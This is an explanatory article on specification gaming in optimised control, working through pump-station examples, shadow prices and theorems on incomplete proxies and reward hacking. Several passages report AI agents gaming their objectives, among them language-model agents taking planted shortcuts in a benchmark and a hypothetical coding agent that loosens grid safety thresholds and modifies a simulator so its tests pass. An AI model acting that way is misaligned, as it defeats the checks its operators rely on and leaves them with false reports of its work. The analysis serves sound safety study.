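# Specification gaming in optimised control: how controllers exploit constraints missing from their models

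## What specification gaming means for an optimising controller

An optimising controller runs a machine by searching for the actions that score best on a stated objective, within stated limits. The search may use an exact mathematical solver, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds candidate solutions over many generations, or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective and limits but isn't what the engineers wanted. It often happens because the problem given to the controller omits a limit that everyone on the site takes for granted.

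### The parts of a control specification

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, names three components of an optimal control problem: a mathematical model of how the system responds to its inputs, the physical constraints, and a performance criterion to maximise or minimise. Engineers call the physical system, such as a chemical works or a drone, the plant, and the mathematical model of it the plant model. A specification must also define which actions the controller may take, how far ahead it plans (the time horizon) and what it can measure.

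Suppose a pump fills a water tank and the price of electricity changes every five minutes. A plan $u$ for the coming day is a list of 288 entries, one for each five-minute slot, and each entry is either "on" or "off". The controller has to solve

$$\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(u) \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

$J(u)$ is the plan's score, here the negative of the electricity bill, so a higher score means a smaller bill. $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted plans. Each $g_i$ is one of the $n$ stated limits, and a plan respects that limit when $g_i(u) \le 0$. For example, if the water must never fall below two metres, $g_1(u)$ is two minus the lowest level that the plan reaches. A second limit might keep the tank from overflowing.

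The best plan runs the pump in the cheap slots and stops it in the expensive ones, which could easily mean dozens of starts in a day. Starting wears out the motor, so whoever maintains the pump would reject the plan. The plan must therefore also satisfy $h(u) \le 0$, where $h(u)$ is the number of starts minus the number the motor tolerates. This limit is real but missing from the optimisation problem, which makes it an unmodelled constraint.

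Let $u^*$ be the best plan for the problem as written, and let $u'$ be the best plan that also respects the omitted constraint $h$. The score $J(u^*)$ can't be lower than $J(u')$, because removing a constraint only adds plans to choose from. If $J(u^*)$ is strictly higher, then $u^*$ must break $h$, and all of the extra score comes from doing so, because a plan that respected $h$ would also have been available in the stricter problem.

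In practice the controller doesn't have the true $J$ and $g_i$ either. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) therefore writes the problem twice. In the first version the objective and limits depend on $y^p(u)$, the plant's real output for inputs $u$, and in the second they depend on $y(u, \theta)$, a model's prediction with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A computer can solve just the second version, because the only way to learn $y^p(u)$ is to try an input on the plant and take a noisy measurement.

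Both versions contain the same list of limits, though. *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also treats the plant's dynamics as unknown but applies the same constraint function to the model and the plant. Control theory can help an engineer a great deal when the equations are slightly wrong, but much of it assumes a complete list of limits, and $h$ is by definition missing from that list.

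A controller can also miss a limit because of its time horizon or its measurements. In model predictive control (MPC), a widely used method, the controller plans $N$ steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the plant and plans again. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) studies the case where the controller computes its actions with a surrogate model and applies them to the real plant. The score leaves out harm that occurs after step $N$, so wear that takes years to break a motor doesn't affect a one-day plan unless an engineer adds a penalty for it. Repeated measurement won't help if no sensor detects the wear.

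A long industrial specification can still leave things out. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) describes an optimiser that picks a steady operating point for a simulated wastewater works, with 239 decision variables, 225 equations and 255 inequality limits. Of these limits, 225 only prevent quantities in the model from being negative. Another 28 are the upper and lower bounds on 14 control inputs, one caps a storage tank at 320 cubic metres, and one requires the works to cover its own energy use. Because the optimiser picks a steady state, it cannot include a limit on how quickly a pump may change speed. Any such limit has to go into another layer of the control system.

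### The definition and its two categories

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual definition: "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its first example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

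Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, for the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. This matters for control because a missing limit on motor starts isn't strictly a mistake in the objective, since the pump's owner does want to reduce the electricity bill.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, divides specification gaming into two overlapping categories. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed. Agents that learned to play the dungeon game *NetHack* for points stayed on the early levels killing monsters, because points were a poor measure of progress through the dungeon. In the second, the scoring rule may be reasonable, but the environment lets the agent do things that the designers thought impossible or had not forbidden. Designers usually repair the first kind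 by changing the reward, and the second by fixing a bug or enforcing a constraint that they had left implicit. In the notation above, $J$ is wrong in the first category, while in the second $h$ is missing or the plant model is faulty.

The boundary between the first and second categories is blurry, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, mentions a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while it drains its battery to a dangerous level. An engineer could subtract battery use from the reward or forbid the charge to fall below some floor, and either change would repair the same omission. Dharna and colleagues sort one of their cases by its repair. Agents in the strategy game *StarCraft II* had learned to run out of the area where they had control, so that the game's own software took over and fought for them. The case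 falls in the second category because the researchers changed the boundary rules, but it would have fallen in the first if they had penalised the agents instead.

Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment. This distinction is of little use for a controller that was never trained and solves its problem afresh every few minutes.

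### Why engineers leave limits out

Dharna and colleagues argue that experts rely on knowledge they rarely formalise, so they can forget to encode the limits that seem most obvious to them. For example, one controller stabilised a fusion plasma with coils that no engineer would have used for that purpose because of the mechanical strain. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that false assumptions in a specification are mostly details that never occurred to the designer. If that is right, asking the designer to check the list of limits again will be of limited help.

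Designers leave out other limits because past operation never came near them and because every limit makes the problem slower to solve. Electricity grid operators, for example, must decide each day which power stations to switch on, and every transmission line adds a capacity limit to that calculation. Pineda, Morales and Jiménez-Cordero (2019), in *Data-Driven Screening of Network Constraints for Unit Commitment*, tested ways of deleting such limits on a standard network with 120 lines. Their "naive" method deletes the limit of every line that never reached capacity in 300 days of past data. It removed 94.2% of the line limits and cut the computing time to 33.9% of the original. Over the 60 test days it caused no error in cost and no shortfall.

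Leaving limits out is often sensible, but it is hard to know which ones are safe to drop. When Pineda and colleagues deleted all the line limits, the resulting choice of power stations looked 4.08% cheaper, but with the real limits restored, it left a mismatch between supply and demand equal to 3.39% of demand. Even deleting only the limits that the true optimum doesn't touch led to some wrong choices. They explain this with a toy problem: maximise $x + y$, where $x$ is at most 4 and $y$ is a whole number no greater than 3.5. The best answer is $x = 4$, $y = 3$, which doesn't touch the limit at 3.5. But if that limit is deleted, leaving only a looser one at 4.5, the best answer changes to $y = 4$.

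Pineda and colleagues also point out that whether a limit is idle depends on the objective. A limit that never mattered while operators ran the plant by habit may matter a great deal once an optimiser runs it to minimise cost. Past data are an especially poor guide if the operators knew about the limit and stayed away from it, because the records then look the same as they would if the limit didn't exist.

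Some limits are hard to measure or to express as a formula. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over, a rule that is easy to state but hard to write as a function. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) notes that human drivers keep a minimum distance from other cars that varies with the traffic, the rules of the road and even the weather. Both papers belong to research that tries to infer such limits from what experts do. The intuition is that if an expert avoids behaviour that would have earned a high reward, a hidden constraint probably forbids it.

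### Gaming, error and ingenuity

A controller can perform poorly without gaming its specification. The solver in the wastewater example finds only a locally optimal operating point, and whether it converges depends on the initial guess. If it stops at a mediocre point, the score $J$ is mediocre too, and anyone watching the score can see the problem. A controller that games its specification scores well, so operators can't detect gaming from the score alone.

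Model error is harder to separate from gaming. No model matches its plant exactly, and *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) observes that the mismatch will invariably leave the plant in a suboptimal state, possibly one that violates constraints. Random error of this sort can make a plan look better or worse than it is, whereas in gaming the search selects a plan because errors in the specification make it look better. The two can overlap, because a search through many plans tends to favour those that the model happens to overestimate.

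Both *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* and del Rio Chanona and colleagues discuss modifier adaptation, a method for correcting ordinary model error. After each round, it compares the model with plant measurements and adds correction terms to the cost and to each constraint function. This can correct a limit that is in the wrong place, but not one that is missing from the problem, because there is no constraint function to correct.

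Some unexpected solutions are welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37, which broke with conventional wisdom and helped it win the game. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, but concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. They add that for someone who is only testing a learning algorithm, the flipped block is even a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to earn the reward.

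The lack of an objective test for specification gaming seems less damaging for controllers than for games, because some failures, such as a burnt-out motor, are clearly unintended. But many limits are matters of judgement, such as how much wear to accept to save a given amount of electricity. In those cases, whether the controller is gaming its specification depends on what the owners wanted. A claim of gaming is much more convincing if somebody recorded the intended objective before seeing the result. Otherwise, people who dislike an unfamiliar plan can too easily decide afterwards that it broke a rule.

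### Why intent doesn't matter

The DeepMind definition does not refer to what the controller knows or wants. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm, and Dharna and colleagues write that the *NetHack* agents "did not know" their behaviour was undesirable. An exact solver returns the pump plan with dozens of starts for the same reason a trained policy would, which is that the plan scores best. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the problem can arise in any system that maximises an objective, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.

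Research on language models does examine intent, but separately from whether a model hacked a task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) first establishes that models hacked a task and then considers whether they did so deliberately, citing their written reasoning and their tendency to repeat a hack. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. A separate classifier examined what the agents had written and found that in 404 of these runs (59.3%) the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid, but the other 277 still count as reward hacking.

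### What kinds of evidence there are

A mathematical proof, for example that optimisation drives omitted quantities to their minimum, holds for any plant that meets its assumptions, but whether a given plant meets them must be checked separately. Plans from exact solvers measure the effect in a particular model, and a certified optimum rules out poor optimisation as the explanation. Simulation experiments can track the intended objective alongside the proxy, which is the objective the controller actually receives. However, experimenters must write down the intended objective to measure it, so any omission from the proxy is deliberate.

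Reported cases show that specification gaming happens without anyone staging it, but not how often. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, 16 of the 26 accounts are new and come first-hand from the scientists involved, which is good evidence that the events took place. However, the collection covers only surprises, so it leaves out projects where nothing unexpected happened. Measurements from running plants are the closest to practice, but they are limited to what the sensors record, and the sensors may well not measure a constraint that was left out of the model.

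*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate. It says a defensible report should state, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The last item applies directly to controllers, because an engineer can put $h$ back into the problem, solve it again, and measure how much the score falls.

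## Theory of omitted constraints and omitted costs

An engineer can add a missing limit to a model of a two-pump station and solve the problem again by hand. The station must deliver 100 cubic metres of water an hour. Each cubic metre costs 2 dollars through pump A and 3 dollars through pump B. The operators have always split the flow evenly, which costs 250 dollars an hour. An optimiser that minimises the cost runs pump A at 100 and pump B at zero, for 200 dollars. But pump A isn't safe above 60 cubic metres an hour, which everyone at the station knows but nobody wrote down. The cheapest plan within that limit runs A at 60 and B at 40, for 240 dollars.

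The optimiser therefore appears to save 50 dollars an hour compared with the operators, but 40 of those dollars come from breaking the limit, and a safe plan can save only 10.

### The value of a missing limit

Suppose pump A's limit were 61 instead of 60. One more cubic metre would move from B to A, and the bill would fall by 1 dollar. This is the shadow price of the limit: the improvement in the objective from loosening the limit by one unit. The optimiser exceeds the limit by 40 units, so

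$$\text{false saving} = \text{shadow price} \times \text{breach} = 1 \times 40 = 40 \text{ dollars an hour}.$$

The multiplication is exact here because the shadow price stays at 1 dollar from 60 to 100, but often it falls as the breach grows. If the station had a third pump that could move 20 cubic metres an hour at 2.20 dollars per cubic metre, pump A would first replace B's water, saving 1 dollar per cubic metre, and then the third pump's, saving only 20 cents. The best safe plan would cost 224 dollars and the unsafe plan would still cost 200, so the false saving would be 24 dollars. In any convex problem (roughly, one where a blend of two permitted plans is also permitted and costs no more than the average of the two), the false saving is at most the shadow price at the true limit times the breach.

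A limit has a shadow price above zero only if it is active, meaning that the best plan reaches it. If pump A were safe up to 120, leaving the limit out would change nothing, because the station never needs more than 100. The same is true if A costs 4 dollars per cubic metre, since all the water then goes through B. In a convex problem, leaving out an inactive limit never lowers the minimum cost. Suppose the limit is inactive at the best safe plan, but some unsafe plan is cheaper. A small enough step from the safe plan towards the unsafe one would lower the cost and still be safe, so the safe plan wasn't the best one. Pumps that can only be on or off don't allow small steps, which is why Pineda and colleagues could construct a whole-number problem where removing an inactive limit changed the answer.

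The operators' records wouldn't show pump A's limit, because they always ran the pump at 50, perhaps out of caution or perhaps just because they liked an even split.

The 40 dollars is what the optimiser gains by breaking the limit. The damage to pump A is separate and could range from a little extra maintenance to a ruined motor.

### Missing costs

Sometimes there is no sharp limit, only a cost that nobody included. Suppose pump A can safely run at any speed, but running it at $x$ cubic metres an hour causes $x^2/120$ dollars of wear each hour. The full hourly cost is then

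$$2x + 3(100 - x) + \frac{x^2}{120} = 300 - x + \frac{x^2}{120}.$$

An extra unit through A saves 1 dollar of pumping and adds about $x/60$ dollars of wear. The two balance at $x = 60$, so the best plan is the same as before. The optimiser still picks 100 because it doesn't include the wear.

| Flow through A (m³/h) | Pumping bill (dollars/h) | Wear (dollars/h) | Full cost (dollars/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
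| 50 (operators) | 250.00 | 20.83 | 270.83 |
| 60 (best plan) | 240.00 | 30.00 | 270.00 |
| 100 (optimiser) | 200.00 | 83.33 | 283.33 |

The bill shows a saving of 50 dollars, but the station is 12.50 dollars an hour worse off than it was with the operators. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this kind of comparison to define reward hacking as an optimised policy doing worse on the true objective than a trusted base policy. The operators' plan was also within a dollar of the best possible one, so there was little to gain from optimising.

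A safety limit of 60 and a wear cost lead to the same plan at these prices, but not at every price. If pump B's price rose to 4 dollars, running A at 100 would be worth the wear, but a safety limit would still hold it at 60. An engineer repairing the specification therefore has to know which of the two was missing.

### Why optimisers use up what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in general. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. For the pumping station, these might include the money left in the budget and the remaining life of pump A. A state $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ lists the attributes' values. The person's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for shared resources, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute.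 Each attribute also has a minimum value $b_i$.

The person can't write down all of $U$, so the optimiser receives a proxy $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. It starts from some initial state and moves through feasible states until it has pushed the proxy as high as it can go. By their Theorem 1, if this process converges to a state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

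In other words, everything that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum.

To prove this, suppose the process settles at a state where some unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the shared resource, which the optimiser can use to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the process had not reached the maximum. In the pump example, the optimiser likewise keeps shifting pumping from B to A as long as this improves the score and no stated limit forbids it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the model, quotes a similar observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an optimiser will often set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

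The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The proxy and $C$ are continuous, and the proxy always rises with the attributes it mentions, so there is no point at which the optimiser has enough of them.
- Every attribute draws on the shared resource, so sacrificing any one of them makes room for more of another.
- The optimiser really does reach the maximum, and the process converges.

The model also includes no uncertainty. Neth points out that the theorem describes only where the process ends. Without further assumptions about the path, we can't infer how quickly the unmentioned attributes decline, so a controller that stops early might do little harm.

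### When the loss outweighs the gain

It isn't necessarily bad for an attribute missing from the proxy to end up at its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth gives an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, where $x + y$ can't exceed 5 and true utility is $x + 2y$. Optimising a proxy that counts only $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum. This is also the best outcome under the true utility, because each unit of $y$ is worth twice as much as a unit of $x$ and uses the same amount of the resource.

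More often, a trade is worthwhile at first and then becomes harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy can raise the total to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a total of only 14.1. Anyone who checked halfway would have concluded that the proxy was working well.

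Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and utility at least $u$, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than $u$. This condition holds if and only if, for every $u$, every incomplete proxy and every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits, a low enough floor $b_k$ guarantees that full optimisation leaves utility no higher than $u$.

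Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of shared resource spent on it. The set is compact if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the resource cost of another unit of any attribute always stays above some positive number. The important part is diminishing returns. Each further gain in the proxy is worth less, while each further sacrifice elsewhere hurts at least as much as the last one.

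Neth makes two criticisms of Theorem 2. One is that compactness alone doesn't guarantee that utility falls. In his example, true utility is $x + y$, the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither feature can go below zero. Optimising a proxy that counts only $x$ leads to about $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$. If the world starts at $(3, 3)$, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at $(2, 2)$, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because $y$ can lose only 2 before it reaches its floor, while $x$ gains 2.25. The theorem covers only cases where the floor is low enough for utility to fall.

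Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, even though optimising a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If you squash $x + y$ in the example through an S-shaped curve so that utility stays between 0 and 1, compactness fails, but optimising the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner. Neth builds an alternative condition on the idea that in the truly best states, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. If so, Theorem 1 is enough to show that fully optimising the proxy misses the best state. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited loss, but it fits the two-pump station much better.

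### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and then combine them. One is to make the optimiser keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its initial value. Any rise in a suitable proxy is then an equal rise in true utility, because nothing else has changed. They concede that this is hard in practice, since it means protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

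The other remedy is to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either by supplying a new proxy or by switching the optimiser off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the optimiser could drastically reduce an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the person can react. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

They therefore also assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only as far as the proxy gains from it. The person can then choose a proxy containing the $J$ attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Close to the current state, any improvement in this proxy also improves true utility. If the optimiser moves slowly enough compared with the interval between checks, the person can repeat this process many times, updating the proxy each time. The guarantee ends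 when the most sensitive attribute left out of the proxy matters as much as the ones included.

Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. At each step the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the others fixed. If $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, this procedure converges to the best feasible state. At the pumping station, it would mean raising pump A's flow by a few units, inspecting the pump, and revising the objective before going further. The guarantee depends on the inspector noticing the wear and knowing how much it matters, and the model assumes both.

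### Hackable proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results depend on diminishing returns and shared resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start instead from the standard setting of reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two permitted policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

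$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score never lowers the true score.

In the main example, a household robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues explain that omissions are harmless here as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes. A proxy can also fail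 by giving rooms the wrong weights. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives each room 1 point wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

Their main theorem shows that unhackable proxies are rare. If the permitted policies include all policies that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces. Unless the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward line up, they cross, and near any crossing there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The problem remains even among only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

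The pumping station with the wear cost shows why random policies matter. Suppose the controller must choose a steady flow of at most 60 through pump A. In this range, a higher flow lowers both the pumping bill and the full cost, so the bill is an unhackable proxy. If the controller instead tosses a coin every hour to run A at either 0 or 60, the average bill is 270 dollars and the average full cost is 285. A steady flow of 29 has a bill of 271 dollars and a full cost of 278. The coin toss therefore has a lower bill but a higher full cost than this steady flow, even though it never exceeds the limit of 60.

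If a finite list of policies includes at least two that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. A list of fixed pump schedules would qualify. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the electricity bill may not be one.

Under this definition, a narrow objective is not automatically safe, but a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", since a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no optimiser would ever encounter it. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score counts against the proxy, though an optimiser is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should measure hackability by how likely an optimiser is to encounter the badly ranked policies.

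### Proxies that are almost right

A natural response to these results is to make the proxy more accurate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate it would have to be. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it with unlimited power drives the true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the optimisation method.

In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and the proxy may be wrong about some fraction of them. If no state has a true value of 1 and the values aren't all equal, a proxy can be catastrophic by being wrong about just one state, because it can give the worst state a value of 1. One example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, turning only one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and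 turning both causes a crash, worth 0. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is right about three quarters of the states, and an optimiser will choose the crash. Each added switch doubles the number of states, so with 20 switches, a proxy that is wrong about fewer than one state in a million could still be catastrophic.

The result is less severe when people consider many states perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then score all of those states too low, or an optimiser might choose one of them. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and there are at least three different values, the proxy has to be wrong about at least 101 states. But a proxy with fewer errors isn't necessarily safe, because an optimiser could still choose a bad state that ties for the highest score.

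Cross and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds, where a state is a point in a box and values change smoothly, no accuracy test short of perfection excludes catastrophic proxies. If a test requires the proxy to be within some tolerance of the true value at nearly all randomly sampled points, some catastrophic proxy will pass, however small the tolerance and the permitted share of failures. They construct this proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at its worst point. The worst state then gets the highest score, but random sampling almost never hits the spike.

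Cross and colleagues call this construction "not particularly natural" and stress that the theorem doesn't establish how likely such a proxy is. That is a serious limitation for an engineer, who wants to know what the errors in an ordinary specification will do, because those errors don't usually look like spikes at the worst possible point. But some come close. For example, a pump may run well at almost every speed but shake itself apart in a narrow band around a resonance. A missing safety rule at the railway junction would produce the same error as the catastrophic proxy.

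They also study proxies that include every attribute and always count more of each as better, but get the trade-offs wrong. If the set of feasible states is bounded, optimising such a proxy can lower the true value to a given level exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true value that low. The Pareto frontier consists of the states where you can't improve one attribute without giving up another. For instance, a restaurant's purchasing agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction and still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The pumping station behaves the same way if an engineer includes the wear but estimates it at a tenth of its true cost. At 100 cubic metres an hour, one more unit through pump A would still appear to save more than it costs, so the optimiser picks the same plan as it would with no wear cost.

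### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not actions. The agent learns how its environment works and then finds the policy with the highest expected score on this proxy objective.

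They define catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the values of two uninformed approaches. The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best average result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless. In their example of a power company, $V_0$ is the value of the grid as people run it today. The "primordial value" $\overline{V}$ is the best average result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be much worse, because a capable agent can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

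If the agent does reach the safety threshold, then under their conditions the proxy $\hat{r}$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big), \qquad q = \overline{V} + \frac{\overline{\sigma}}{2}.$$

$\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the result when the agent pursues an unrelated goal. The term $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two probabilities are, and it grows as $q$ approaches zero. $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the designer must describe many acceptable alternatives, so the bound grows.

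The theorem's conditions are restrictive. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, and must follow the same distribution. They must also be independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. The designer must fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent must then optimise it perfectly. The true rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and $\overline{V}$ must not be negative.

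Whether the bound is "prohibitively large", as Marklund and colleagues claim, depends heavily on the values assumed. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than a modest data set. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. The $d_{\text{KL}}$ term would be that large only if $q$ were extraordinarily close to zero.

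They also consider a version where outcomes fall into groups that share the same reward, and argue that the bound can stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally hard to attain. This seems unlikely for most plants. "Pump A runs below 60" describes a huge group of outcomes, and a capable controller can nearly always attain one of them. An engineer can specify the whole group with one inequality, so the difficulty is remembering to include it.

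The power-grid example from Marklund and colleagues is a better guide to what might go wrong. They imagine a coding agent that is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

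They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. It applies to an agent that stays close to the best uninformed policies instead of fully optimising the proxy. As long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others, some proxy with as little information as you like will improve on $V_0$ at a suitably low level of optimisation. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level for a particular machine.

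### How well the assumptions fit a real plant

The results about unlimited loss fit most plants poorly because physical damage is limited. Pump A can lose no more than its remaining life, and the owner can replace it. As in Neth's example, the distance from the starting point down to the worst possible outcome is what matters. That distance may be slight for a small pump, but a limited loss at a fusion device or a dam could still be far greater than anything an optimiser might save.

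The benefit of pumping also stops growing once the station delivers the 100 cubic metres of water an hour it needs, whereas Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumes a proxy that always increases with the attributes it includes. Once demand is met in the cheapest way, pushing pump A harder gains nothing, even if the motor could survive slightly more strain. A cost-minimising controller is closer to the theorem's assumption than one that only has to keep a temperature within a band, because it can usually save more money.

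Not every omitted quantity competes with the objective. Moving all the water to pump A shortens A's life but lengthens B's, although both are omitted. Shortening B's life would free nothing that the optimiser could use, so the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. The attributes at risk are those that the optimiser can convert into a better score, and an engineer can look for them by asking what each saving would use up.

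The shadow-price calculation still applies under these restrictions. It works for a small station with two pumps, provided that the model predicts the plant's response correctly, and it doesn't require unlimited losses or an all-powerful optimiser. An engineer who suspects a missing limit can add it at a plausible value, solve the problem again and see how much of the saving disappears. In the original example, overloading pump A saves 40 dollars an hour, so it would take 500 hours to pay for a 20,000-dollar motor and would lose money if the motor failed sooner.

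## Theory of errors in the plant model

The calculations for the two-pump station assumed that the model predicts the plant correctly. When it doesn't, optimisation can make the errors matter more than they would if an engineer chose a plan by habit or at random.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an engineer must choose one of ten settings for a machine. All ten would produce 100 units an hour, but the engineer has only a model's estimates. Each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. The engineer picks the setting with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 107.7, which is 7.7 more than the machine will produce.

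The winning estimate is too high because the engineer chose it for being high. If $F(v)$ is the chance that one estimate falls below $v$, and $f(v)$ is the corresponding density, the chance that all $n$ estimates fall below $v$ is $F(v)^n$. The highest estimate therefore averages

$$\int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v) \, dv.$$

For ten normal estimates this comes to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 units. The gap grows with the number of settings:

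| Settings compared | Predicted output of the winner | Delivered output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 107.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 116.2 | 100 |

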